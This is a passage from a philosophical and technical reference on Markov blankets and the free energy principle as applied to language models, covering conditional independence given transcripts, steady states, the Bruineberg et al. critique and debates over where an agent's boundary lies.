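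Their other system was a network of six binary units that influence one another at random. When the influences were symmetric, so that each unit affected its neighbour as strongly as the neighbour affected it, the network settled into equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was zero. When the influences were asymmetric, the conditional mutual information was positive and grew as the network moved further from equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that six variables is a small system, and their results leave open whether blankets are more common in large ones.

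Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that the influence rules do not guarantee a blanket, and they derive the extra conditions under which a linear system has one. The conditions are that certain products of matrix entries equal zero. If each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, most entries are already zero, and the probability that the products are zero approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. They leave the question of whether real systems are local in this way to future work. Locality is plausible for molecules in a cell but less plausible for a transformer, because attention lets each position draw on every earlier one.

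Other defenders changed the condition instead. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the critics' derivations are largely correct and conjectures that a version based on paths, rather than on states at one moment, would restore the principle's explanatory power. Friston and colleagues' path-integral paper sets out such a version, which requires internal paths to be independent of external paths given blanket paths and does not assume a steady state. This is close to the whole-history condition that Virgo and colleagues recommend, so critics and defenders now largely agree on this point.

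However, *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review written for physicists, still presents the principle with the same-time condition and a steady state. Ramstead and colleagues also concede that in some of the more interesting cases the boundary is a weaker version of a Markov blanket rather than a strict one.

### A coin flip in a conversation

The application to language models that follows is this reference's own. It starts from a property of the transformer that *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) states in its notation: the activations at position t depend on the text only through the tokens from the first to the t-th. With the weights fixed, we can write

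μₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

where the x's are all the tokens received and emitted so far. Someone who has the transcript and the weights can compute the activations exactly. Nothing about the user could improve that computation, and so I(μₜ; η | x₁, …, xₜ) = 0. The random draw that picks each token does not disturb the result, because it reaches later activations only through the token it picked. Rounding differences between machines do not disturb it either, unless they somehow depend on the user.

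Suppose a user flips a fair coin and types the result, "heads" or "tails", at step 1. The model replies "Noted." in either case. At step 2 the user types "ok", whichever way the coin landed, and the network processes this token. The user still remembers the result. The network's activations at "ok" would also depend on the result in practically any trained model, because attention draws on the earlier word.

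Someone who knows only the present tokens, "ok" and "Noted.", has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Inspecting the activations would remove it, so the model and the user share 1 bit of information that the present tokens do not explain. Someone with the whole transcript already knows the state of the coin and would learn nothing more about it from the activations, so the shared information given the transcript is 0 bits.

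The independence does not require the transcript to reveal everything about the user. If the user flips another coin and keeps the outcome private, a reader of the transcript has 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome both before and after inspecting the activations, so the activations and the outcome again share zero information given the transcript.

The partitions differ in what they count as a present sensory or active state, and so they give different answers at step 2.

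| Partition | Blanket states at step 2 | Bits shared given those | Bits shared given the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, counting only the newest tokens | "ok" and "Noted." | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary, counting all tokens still in the context | the entire context | 0 | 0 |
| Outside | the context as read, and the token sampled from it | 0 | 0 |
| Inside | "ok" and "Noted." | 1 | 0 |

The outside partition meets the same-time condition because the context still contains the earlier tokens. The network reads "heads" again at step 2, as if the person in the phone-number example had the page permanently in view. Whether the boundary partition meets the condition depends on how we define a token. If a token is a single event, like a touch on a bacterium's surface, it is over by step 2 and only the whole-history condition holds. If a token is a mark that stays on the blanket for as long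 as it stays in the context, the same-time condition holds too. The inside partition fails the same-time condition because "heads" is now in both the model's memory and the user's, but not in the current state of the blanket.

The zero in the inside partition's last column is the least trivial in the table. On that partition the messages do not determine the internal states, because the reasoning also contains randomly sampled tokens that nobody outside receives. If the model picks one of eight animals in its reasoning for a guessing game, the internal states contain 3 bits that the messages so far may not reveal. The user doesn't have those bits either, so the user and the internal states still share no information beyond what is in the messages. If the application displays the reasoning and the user reads it, they share 3 bits that no message accounts for, and the independence no longer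 holds.

Editing the context can break the independence on the boundary partition. A fixed rule that deletes old reasoning preserves it, because the transcript and the rule together still determine what the network reads. But suppose a developer privately flips a coin and deletes one sentence from the context only if it lands heads. The record of received and emitted tokens is the same either way, but the activations differ and so reveal how the coin landed. The independence is restored only if the record also includes the edits.

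The outside partition has its own weak point, the key-value cache. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some software may drop the oldest tokens but keep the stored keys and values of later ones. In a network with several layers, those stored entries can retain traces of the dropped tokens, because the software computed them while those tokens were still in the context. If "heads" has been dropped but the cached entries for "ok" still carry traces of it, the activations contain information about the coin that the present context lacks, and the same-time condition fails. Recomputing the cache from the remaining tokens fixes this.

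### How little a pass shows

The derivation assumes only that a language model's weights are fixed and that the tokens determine its activations. The log of any deterministic program likewise determines its state. For example, if a program only counts the letters it has received, its log determines the count. The count and the user are therefore independent given the log, so the program passes the whole-history test just as a language model does.

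The letter counter does even better on the same-time test. "Heads" and "tails" both have five letters, so its count doesn't depend on how the coin fell. Given only the present tokens, the counter and the user share 0 bits, whereas the language model and the user shared 1. The counter passes because it has retained nothing about the coin. Memory makes the test harder to pass, so the test is an odd requirement for systems that supposedly model their surroundings.

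The free energy principle requires more than independence. In the path-integral paper, the most likely internal path for a given blanket path is supposed to encode a probability distribution over what is happening outside, so blanket paths that call for different beliefs must lead to different internal states. The letter counter doesn't meet this requirement, because the same count would have to encode both certainty that the coin landed heads and certainty that it landed tails. The language model's activations differ between the two cases. But Aguilera and colleagues point out that, in linear systems, a mapping between the most likely internal and external states can exist with or without a blanket. Independence doesn't show whether a model represents its user, so finding out requires examining the activations themselves.

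Failing the whole-history test would be more informative than passing it. If the activations contained information about the user that could not be inferred from the transcript, the weights and the record of edits, that information would have to come from an input missing from the description, such as a microphone or a file from an earlier session that the software feeds in unrecorded. The test is more useful for finding inputs missing from a proposed partition than for identifying a special kind of system.

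Treating the weights as fixed also hides a dependence between the model and the user that the transcript does not screen off. Suppose two evenly matched teams played a final last year, and the result appears both in the model's training text and in the newspaper that the user reads. If the conversation never touches on the final, someone who has the transcript but does not know the weights has 1 bit of uncertainty about who won. If the two possible results would have led to different weights, the activations differ as well, and someone who inspected them could in principle work out who won. The user also knows who won. Even given the transcript, the model and the user therefore share 1 bit of information, because the result reached both of them before the conversation began.

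Treating the weights as known removes this bit. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) makes the corresponding point about n-gram models, which predict each token from only the last few: after fitting, the original text affects what the model generates only through the fitted probabilities and the starting context. The same is true of a language model, with its weights in place of the fitted probabilities. Under the whole-history condition, we can take the starting states as given, and these include the weights.

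Whether we should take the weights as given depends on the claim. The claim that a particular model, with its particular weights, is independent of its user given the transcript is true but nearly trivial. A claim about language models in general, or about a model whose weights nobody has inspected, has to account for everything training put into the weights. To screen that off, the history would have to include every text and human rating that shaped them. The training partition, which counts training text as sensory, supplies part of that history, but no single conversation does.

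### Does a finite conversation have a steady state?

Where the free energy principle relies on the same-time condition, it usually relies on a steady state too. Biehl and colleagues analyse a version that assumes a steady state, Friston and colleagues stipulate one in their reply, and Aguilera and colleagues list it among their assumptions. A conversation is a poor candidate for a steady state because its context grows with each token. When the fifty-first token is added, the probability that the context is fifty tokens long drops from one to zero.

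In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat every possible context, up to the maximum length, as one state of a Markov chain. Contexts shorter than the window are transient, meaning that the chain never returns to them, because each step adds a token. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest, so the chain moves only among full windows. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any prompt. A conversation that ends before the window is full passes only through transient states, which have zero probability under the stationary distribution.

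Longer conversations do not help much. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the steady state after n steps by

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where K is the length of the window and ε is the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in K steps. They illustrate the speed of convergence with a toy model that has a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three. At temperature 1 it needed about 300 steps, at temperature 2 about 30, and at temperature 0.2 it had not arrived after a million. For a realistic model ε is minute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ full windows, so ε cannot exceed 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹, and the bound guarantees nothing within any conversation that could take place. The actual chain may settle sooner than the bound requires.

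Even if it did settle, that would be a strange setting for studying a model and its user. The stationary distribution does not depend on the prompt, so by then the coin flip from step 1 would have left no trace in the text. The theorem also describes a model that continues its own output forever, with nobody else writing. An actual conversation stops when the user leaves. If we add "finished" as a state, every conversation ends up there, which is technically a steady state, but the model and user no longer exchange any text in it.

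One could instead look for the steady state in a whole service. A service that runs thousands of conversations at once, with new ones starting as old ones finish, might have a stable mix of short and long contexts as long as its traffic stays the same. A conversation picked at random would then have a fixed probability of being at its fiftieth token. The steady state would belong to the service rather than to any single conversation. The same-time condition would still fail wherever it failed before, because a user who has just typed "ok" would remember a coin that the newest tokens do not mention.

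The path-based version suits a conversation better because, as Ramstead and colleagues stress, it needs no steady state. But it makes other assumptions that a language model does not meet as it stands. Friston and colleagues describe a system whose states change continuously, driven by smooth Gaussian noise. They represent a path by its position, speed, acceleration and so on at one instant, but a token drawn from a vocabulary has no speed. The independence carries over to token sequences, since the unrolled product above needs only separate steps, but the theorem that internal paths look like inference does not follow from independence alone. Someone would have to prove a version of it for discrete tokens. Until then, a modeller can still assume that an agent minimises free energy and test how well the assumption fits, an approach that Biehl and colleagues say their criticisms do not affect.

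Experiments on the long-run behaviour of language-model agents seem at first relevant to the same-time condition. In the six-unit network that Aguilera and colleagues studied, the blanket was exact when the influences were symmetric. Symmetry gives the network detailed balance, which means that in the steady state it makes every move as often as the reverse move. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested for it in language-model agents. They gave three models a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, such as WIZARDS, and asked for another such word, 20,000 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough for a proper test. Under detailed balance, a model should be as likely to cycle through any three words in one direction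 as in the other, after allowing for how often it visits each word. Across 140 triplets, the likelihoods for the two directions agreed within the margin of error.

Song and colleagues also recorded 50,228 transitions of a more elaborate agent that searched for mathematical formulas. They used these transitions to estimate a score for each formula, then checked whether differences in score matched the observed ratio of forward to backward moves. The correlation was 0.92, which is good but short of exact balance.

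These experiments don't measure whether a model is independent of its user. Each state is everything the agent retains at that step, a word or a formula, with no user and no division into inside and outside. The agents could also return to an earlier state, because each new word replaced the last one. In an ordinary conversation, the context only grows until the window is full. The model can add "slippery" but can't remove it, so the reverse move has probability zero and detailed balance fails at the first token. This failure doesn't count against a blanket, because on the outside partition the same-time condition holds whether or not the moves balance, since the network reads the whole context at every step.

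## Can a Markov blanket show where an agent ends?

The independence that defines a Markov blanket holds for a letter counter as well as for a language model, so it can't single out an agent on its own. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this problem is general. On their account, nobody can use a Markov blanket to discover where an agent ends, because they must decide what is inside the blanket before they can find it. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 35 commentaries, some of which defend the blanket.

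### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two things that are both called Markov blankets. A Pearl blanket is a set of variables in a model, which people can use to work out which other variables they can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map, which exist only on paper, and Friston blankets to the mountains and rivers the map represents.

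Bruineberg and colleagues find that writers on the free energy principle move without comment from using a Markov blanket to describe a boundary to treating the blanket as the boundary itself. Allen and Friston (2018), for example, write that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", and on the next page that the boundary is "known technically as a Markov blanket". Ramstead and co-workers (2019) call their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", meaning that they concern what exists, and present their method as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". In an earlier version of their paper, Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Ramstead and co-workers also write of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*. This conflicts with the claim that systems carve out their own boundaries, because it means the researcher chooses where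 the blanket goes.

The two kinds of blanket belong to different research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an animal uses a model to work out hidden causes, and Pearl blankets shorten the calculation. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to this. In "inference within a model", researchers draw a network that contains both an agent and its environment, and treat one part as inferring the state of the other. These researchers need a reason to think that the divisions in the network match divisions in the world. All four partitions of a language model belong to this second programme, because each represents the model and its surroundings together and sets a boundary between them.

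### Choosing the inside first

Friston's *Life as we know it* gives the best-known demonstration that blankets form by themselves, using a simulated "primordial soup" of particles in a viscous fluid. The particles exert short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces on one another, but a third of them cannot affect the others electrochemically. After a while they gather into a blob. Friston then tabulates which particles affect which and labels the eight most densely connected as internal. He applies Pearl's rule only after this step, taking the eight particles' parents, children and children's other parents as the blanket. On a plot, the blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

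Bruineberg and colleagues list the choices behind this picture. The number eight could have been larger or smaller. The table records electrochemical influences but omits Newtonian ones, and a different threshold for what counts as an influence would have produced a different table. The membrane-like shape is unsurprising, because particles with short-range forces mostly affect their neighbours. In an earlier version of the paper, they explicitly conclude that the blanket does not define what is inside, and that one can identify the blanket only after labelling something as internal.

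In a later paper, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Friston and co-workers accept that any coupled system has a vast number of such partitions and that choosing different internal states to start from gives a different one. The dispute is therefore over whether a boundary that depends on this choice can still be a discovery about the system.

The rule does little to constrain the choice, as this reference's own application of it to a transformer shows. A three-layer transformer reading the three tokens "The pavement is" computes nine sets of activations, one for each layer at each token. Each set depends on the layer below at the same token and at earlier ones, and the top layer's set at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

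| What we call internal | Its blanket under Pearl's rule |
|---|---|
| The second-layer activations at "pavement" | six of the other eight sets of activations |
| All three sets at "is" | the three tokens, four sets of activations at earlier tokens, and the next token |
| All nine sets | the three tokens and the next token |

In the first row, the parents are the first-layer activations at "The" and "pavement", and the children are the third-layer activations at "pavement" and "is". The children's other parents are the second-layer activations at "The" and "is". The parents alone would also work as a blanket, because the network is deterministic and they determine the result. But the rule gives a correct answer for any starting point. In the second row, the blanket even includes much of what the key-value cache preserves.

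Most people would prefer the third row, which matches the boundary partition, because they already think of the network as one thing and the text as its input and output. But the independence holds just as well in the first row, where the "inside" is a list of numbers in the middle of a computation.

### A doctor's hammer in the patient's blanket

Suppose that we have a good reason for choosing certain internal states. The blanket can still end up in a strange place, as Bruineberg and colleagues show with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg deliberately, and somebody else can move it by kicking it. As a Bayesian network:

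doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← motor command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← someone else's kick

If the internal state is the motor command from the patient's brain, its parent is the patient's intention and its child is the firing of the spinal neurons. The hammer is another parent of that firing, so it is also in the blanket, for the same reason that rain was in the sprinkler's blanket. If the neurons have fired, the brain may well have sent a command, but learning that the hammer struck makes a command less likely.

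Friston's rule for dividing the blanket makes the hammer a sensory state, because it depends on the doctor's intention, which is external. On any ordinary view, the hammer is part of the patient's environment. Choosing the spinal neurons as the internal state still leaves the hammer on the blanket, because it is then one of their parents. That choice also adds the other person's kick to the blanket, because the kick is another parent of the leg movement.

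If the blanket includes the other parents, it can contain objects that nobody would count as part of an agent or its senses. But omitting them breaks the independence, which was the reason for using a Markov blanket to find the boundary.

One might object that the network is too coarse, since a hammer does not act on spinal neurons directly. It stretches the tendon, which produces a nerve signal. Bruineberg and colleagues agree, but reply that the same objection applies to any finer network, because there is always a cause still closer to the inside. They quote Anderson (2017), who follows the regress down to "the ions at the last gate".

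The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, though it doesn't rescue the blanket as a means of discovery. We can add two variables to the network, the stretch of the tendon and the contraction of the muscle:

hammer → tendon stretch → spinal neurons → muscle contraction → leg movement

If we now count the patient's intention, the motor command and the spinal neurons as internal, the blanket consists of the tendon stretch, which is sensory, and the muscle contraction, which is active. The hammer and the kick are outside. This is the division a physiologist would want, but we reached it by knowing that the three internal variables belong to one patient and by adding variables where the patient's nerves meet the rest of the body.

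Ordinary modelling practice doesn't guarantee that a model will include those variables. Bruineberg and colleagues say that modellers usually prefer the simplest network that still predicts their data well. A brain scan that averages over blocks of tissue can't support a model of single neurons, so a modeller with only such scans will find different blankets from one with electrodes, even though both networks may be good models of the same patient.

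### A developer's words in the assistant's turn

Prefill produces the same problem in a language model. A developer can write the start of the assistant's reply, so a number in the assistant's turn has two possible causes:

activations → number in the reply ← developer's insertion

Suppose a language model is asked for 17 × 23, and its activations favour the wrong answer, 401, in 2% of runs. A developer independently inserts 401 in 2% of runs, and the reply contains 401 if either happens. Finding 401 in the reply raises the probability that the activations favoured it from 2% to about 50%. Learning that the developer inserted it lowers the probability back to 2%. The developer's insertion is therefore on the activations' blanket, as the hammer was on the motor command's.

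A finer network that separates the token the sampling code draws from the token that ends up in the context helps here too. The activations directly affect only the drawn token, and later activations depend on whatever the context contains. The blanket then consists of drawn tokens and tokens in the context, and the developer is outside. This is the version of the boundary partition in which a token is active when the code samples it and sensory when the language model reads it back. The influence rules gave no reason to prefer this version to the one where emitted tokens stay active, but the hammer problem does, at least where developers can write in the assistant's turn.

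However, the regress continues. Some software lets a developer raise or lower the scores of particular tokens before the draw, for instance to ban a word. The drawn token then has two causes as well, and to keep the developer outside the blanket we have to move the active state back to the network's unaltered scores. The input side has a similar series, from the characters a user types to token numbers and then to embeddings. A modeller can put the blanket at any of these points, depending on which interference they want to treat as external.

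In their commentary *Redressing the emperor in causal clothing*, Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) argue that an agent has to distinguish inputs caused by its own actions from inputs that would have arrived anyway, and that a statistical link between inside and outside does not give it this ability. They say the agent also needs a representation of its own boundary, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". If they are right, a diagram that keeps the developer outside the model does not show that the model can tell an inserted 401 from one it produced.

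### Blankets as useful descriptions

A defender can accept that the modeller chooses the boundary and reply that modelling works this way. Bruineberg and colleagues call this the instrumentalist position and consider it less problematic than its rivals, but also less interesting. On this view, modelling the world as a network can be useful, but that doesn't imply that the network's boundaries exist in the world.

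Andrews (2022), in *Making reification concrete*, thinks most of the literature never claimed that Markov blankets are more than modelling tools. Andrews compares scientific modelling to a game in which children pretend that sand is lava without forgetting that it is sand. The statements that Bruineberg and colleagues read as claims about nature are then "modelling gambits", meant to help people imagine how a system might be organised. A model yields facts only when researchers connect it to measurements. Andrews still advises researchers who work on the free energy principle to avoid overly suggestive language. This defence fits some of the literature, but it is hard to reconcile with the statement by Ramstead and co-workers that their claims are ontological.

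The instrumental reading works well for a language model. A researcher studying how a network multiplies can treat one layer as the inside, and the blanket is then the set of variables they need to record. Without contradicting the researcher, a company responsible for a deployed assistant can treat the network, the calculator and the word filters together as the inside, because it answers for what they do together.

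Beck (2022), in *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories*, explains that if we find a blanket in our observations, we can ignore whatever is inside it when predicting what happens outside, as long as the boundary persists and we can observe it. This is why most people can ignore what protons are made of. Similarly, someone predicting a user's next message from the full transcript gains nothing by inspecting the model's activations.

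Beck also questions the contrast between map and territory. He argues that all anyone has is models, and that if anything counts as the territory, it is the observations. On this view, a Pearl blanket involves a model's hidden variables and a Friston blanket involves observed ones. But engineers can record a transformer's activations as easily as its tokens, so all three rows of the table above describe blankets among observations, and Beck's proposal does not settle which one to use.

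### Blankets as real boundaries

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of realism about Markov blankets. Literalists hold that the world is itself a network of nested blankets, a view the paper calls "blanket-oriented ontology". Bruineberg and colleagues do not rule this out, but they insist that it is an assumption that needs defending because it does not follow from the mathematics. More moderate realists hold that blankets in a model represent real boundaries, as a line on a map may represent a real river. They need a reason to prefer one model to the others that fit, and anyone who has such a reason has already largely found the boundary.

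One proposal, which Bruineberg and colleagues trace to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, uses free energy to choose among the blankets one could draw. The real boundaries would be those around the systems that minimise free energy, or that minimise it most. But too many things qualify. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) showed that one can describe even a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, as minimising free energy. Similar descriptions exist for the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions. Anyone who uses the criterion to find minds must either accept that a governor has a mind or add another criterion.

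In the commentaries, Kiefer and Hohwy's *Bayesian realism and structural representation* challenges the paper's view of Markov blankets from the realist side. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction between instrumental and ontological readings but propose a continuum between them rather than a sharp line.

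The idea of a continuum is attractive for language models because some of the boundaries one can draw seem more real than others. Engineers can replace the network with a different model and keep the same transcript, calculator and user. They cannot normally replace the second-layer activations at "pavement" with those of another model and expect the rest of the computation to work. The system can therefore be separated at the tokens, which is a good argument for preferring that boundary. The evidence for this comes from how people built the system and what happens when they exchange its parts, not from conditional independence, which is the same for both boundaries.

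Other commentators thought the paper had not gone far enough. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston blankets as a theoretical construct, they do not do what their proponents claim. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, add that a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, does not guarantee a statistical one, because the same-time condition generally fails in systems with feedback.

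In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues replied to the commentaries on their original paper, sorting them by three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them implies about what exists, and what they can explain. The reply ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

### Finding the organism by other means

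López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to identify agents by the way living things maintain themselves rather than by their Markov blankets. They treat Markov blankets and active inference as "derived modeling tools", to be applied after establishing what kind of system is being modeled. They say that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all be described in terms of probabilities and a steady state, so such a description cannot distinguish organisms from the rest. Friston would object to the candle example because a flame has no blanket on his account, but the other examples are enough for the argument.

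Their alternative is to look at where a system's boundaries and controls come from. A cell makes the membrane and the enzymes that keep it going, and it dies if it stops making them. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature stable, but its designer built it and its user sets the target. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on while exchanging matter with its surroundings. They reserve "agency" for a system whose organisation also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with its environment accordingly.

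A language model in ordinary use does not meet López-Díaz and Gershenson's condition for autonomy. It doesn't produce its own weights, the sampling code or the machine it runs on, and it doesn't repair them between tokens. Engineers maintain all of these and decide what counts as the model working properly. A blanket around the model would then be only a convenience, like a blanket around a thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not exclude machines on principle, since their theory covers artificial systems and they present their conditions as open to revision.

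The biological criterion for autonomy is demanding, and someone interested in what software does may not want to wait for software to meet it. People need to trace the effects of an agent that can book flights and delete files, whoever maintains its servers. But anyone who rejects this criterion still has to supply another one before drawing the blanket.

### An agent whose path depends on events

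Sam Eisenstat, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, has a shorter argument against using blankets as boundaries, published by Abram Demski. It applies to any theory that identifies an agent's boundary with a Markov blanket, not only Friston's. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes in a graph. If the nodes stand for what is happening at particular places and times, a fixed set can surround an agent that stays still or moves along a predictable path, but not one that responds to events.

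Suppose a bacterium is equally likely to swim left or right, depending on where there is food. One node describes the contents of the left side at noon, and another describes the contents of the right side at noon. If we put only the left node inside the blanket, we miss the bacterium half the time. If we put both inside, we always include some water that isn't part of it. No choice of nodes contains all of the bacterium and nothing else both when it swims left and when it swims right.

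Finding out which way the bacterium went does not help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution and does not change with the outcome. If we conditioned on the outcome of every variable, all the variables would be trivially independent, and any set of nodes would qualify as a blanket.

We could avoid the problem by using a node for the bacterium's chemistry at noon, wherever the bacterium is, but Demski points out that a model with such a node already labels the agent, so nobody needs a blanket to find it. This is close to the objection that one must choose the inside first, although Eisenstat's argument is based on the agent's movement rather than on the arbitrariness of the starting point.

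John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent. It can be computed from other variables and need not be a set of nodes in the original graph. For example, a purely physical model has no node for the temperature of a person's skin or the light that falls on it, but we can calculate both from the physical state, and both remain well defined as the person walks around.

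Wentworth then objected to this reply that one presumably has to know where the agent is already to know which calculation to perform. Wentworth considered this objection basically correct and concluded that the simplest version of the theory lacks a way to locate the agent, but still held that agents' boundaries are Markov blankets. Demski was less troubled by the objection, because someone can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

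Demski is right about location, but defining skin temperature still requires a rule for what counts as skin. The rule can follow a person through a crowd only because it specifies beforehand which parts of the crowd belong to that person. Demski also mentions a drawback of Wentworth's approach. Derived variables may not fit neatly into a graph of causes and effects, and without one it is hard to say which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs. Active inference needs this distinction to separate sensory states from active ones.

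### An agent that can start a second copy

Software agents make both arguments concrete because an agent can decide during a run where its own computation takes place. The following test is original to this reference. A language-model agent on machine A is repairing a program and runs a check that passes with probability one half. If the check fails, the agent starts a second copy of itself on machine B to work on the fault. If it passes, the agent writes some notes to a file, and machine B runs another customer's job.

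| What we put inside | If the check fails | If the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on machine A | misses the copy | correct |
| Everything on machines A and B | correct | includes another customer's job |
| Every process that this run has started, wherever it is | correct | correct |

The first two rows apply Eisenstat's argument to machines instead of positions. The third row is Wentworth's reply, which works better here than it does for skin because the software that manages the agents can label each run and list the processes that belong to it. The sensory states are then the tokens that enter any process with that label, and the active states are the tokens that leave one.

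The table assumes that the copy is part of the agent. If we regard it as a separate agent, the first row is correct in both cases, and the command that starts the copy is an ordinary action with an effect on the outside world. We can't use independence to choose between these views, because it holds under both. The copy can be external because, given every token that has passed in and out of machine A, that machine's activations carry no further information about the copy. It can also be internal, since the activations on both machines carry no further information about anyone else once we know every token that has passed in and out of either machine. Even the second row gives a valid blanket when machine B is running the other customer's job, although that blanket doesn't enclose a single agent.

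The derived variables also have the weakness that Demski describes. If an operator wipes machine B while the copy is running there, this removes internal states without any token having entered the agent, which breaks the rule that external states may not directly influence internal ones. If machine B is running the other customer's job instead, wiping it is an event in the outside world. To restore the blanket, the record of sensory states would have to include the shutdown of any labelled process, just as it had to include edits to the context.

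Writing to the file causes less trouble if the file is external. The command to write is an active state, the text is a sensory state if the agent reads it later, and the set of internal variables stays the same whether or not the agent writes. But if we count the notes as the agent's memory, as some philosophers count a person's notebook as part of the mind, we face Eisenstat's problem again, because the file contains some of the agent's memory after one result and none after the other. We would need another derived variable, the notes this run has written. Another program that edited the file would also be changing an internal state directly.

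So derived variables can follow an agent that spreads across machines and files, but only under a rule for what belongs to it. One rule is to go by the run's label. Another is to go by weights and count every process that runs the same model as part of the agent, which would include the other customer's job on machine B if it used that model.

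## Is the context window inside the model, outside it or on its boundary?

There are good reasons to put a language model's context window outside the model, inside it or on its boundary, but each reason applies to only part of the text in the window.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 23 chairs for no more than £400. A search tool returns a price of £17 each. The model reasons that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, so the chairs cost £391. The agent saves a note to a file, "23 chairs, £391, awaiting approval", and the next morning the surrounding program starts a new run and loads the note. The agent has now read four kinds of text: a user's message, a tool result, its own reasoning, and a note it saved earlier.

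Philosophers have long argued over a similar question, whether a notebook that somebody relies on can be part of that person's mind, and several now argue it in terms of Markov blankets. The works discussed here are about people and animals, so applying them to a context window is this report's own extension.

### Reasons to put the context outside

Other people and programs can read the context and write to it. The manager could send the whole transcript to a colleague, who could continue it with another company's model. The context also persists when the model is not running, as when the manager's transcript sits in storage overnight. Finally, the model reaches the text only by reading it, much as a person reads a page.

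The first two reasons are weaker than they look. A surgeon can stimulate a patient's brain, but this doesn't put the brain outside the patient's mind. A model's weights also stay in storage between uses, where people with access can copy or change them, and we still count them as part of the model.

The third reason is close to an argument about the brain by Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016). Hohwy assumes that the brain does nothing but reduce the error between the input it predicts and the input it gets, and asks where this puts the edge of the mind. Suppose you find a footprint in the snow outside your window. A burglar would explain the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for a burglar. If somebody suggests that hoaxers made it, you can't use your belief in a burglar to rule that out, because the belief is based on the footprint. The hypothesis and the evidence are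 on one side of a boundary, and whatever made the footprint is on the other side, so you can only infer it.

A brain is in this position with all of its input at once. Hohwy concludes that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement pass to the rest of the body. This puts muscles and the heart outside the mind, along with notebooks and other people. Hohwy's more recent book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, still places all of the mind's activity behind the sensory organs.

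Hohwy accepts that some people rely on a notebook as others rely on memory, but says that the two have different roles in the brain's predictions. Someone who uses a notebook to get to a museum expects to see the notebook's pages along the way, so the brain predicts the notebook as one cause of its input. A remembered address influences what the person expects to see, but the brain doesn't predict the memory itself as a cause.

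By this test, a language model's weights resemble memory and its context resembles the notebook. If training has stored in the weights the fact that 17 × 20 = 340, that fact affects the model's probabilities without ever appearing as input, whereas a written "340" appears as input after the network has given it a probability. The point where tokens become embeddings would correspond to the sensory receptors, and the point where the network's scores pass to the sampling code would correspond to the spinal cord. Stored text would then be external and text as the network reads it would be sensory, as in the outside partition.

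The comparison with a notebook is imperfect, because a person has to infer what is on the page from the light that reaches the eye, while the network receives the tokens exactly. A more general objection is that something one reads may still be part of one's mind. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark (2017) imagines aliens who can store an experience as an exact image, like a screenshot, in an inert part of their bodies. To recall the experience, they retrieve the image and interpret it much as they would something they are seeing. Clark argues that we would still count the stored images as part of the aliens' minds.

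If Clark is right, a text isn't external just because it has to be read. The alien case also closely resembles the context window. The written "340" stays unchanged, does nothing until the network processes it, and goes through the same machinery as a new message.

A transformer also reads differently from a person. In the middle layers, attention to the manager's "£400" draws on activations that lower layers have already computed from those tokens and the words before them, rather than on the tokens alone. A person rereading a page has to start again from the letters, whereas the network reuses its own partly processed results, which is somewhat more like remembering.

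### Reasons to put it inside

On long problems, a language model depends on the intermediate steps it writes down because a transformer passes results only upward through its layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below it, at the same position and at earlier ones. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the sampling code turns it into a token and the network reads that token at the next position.

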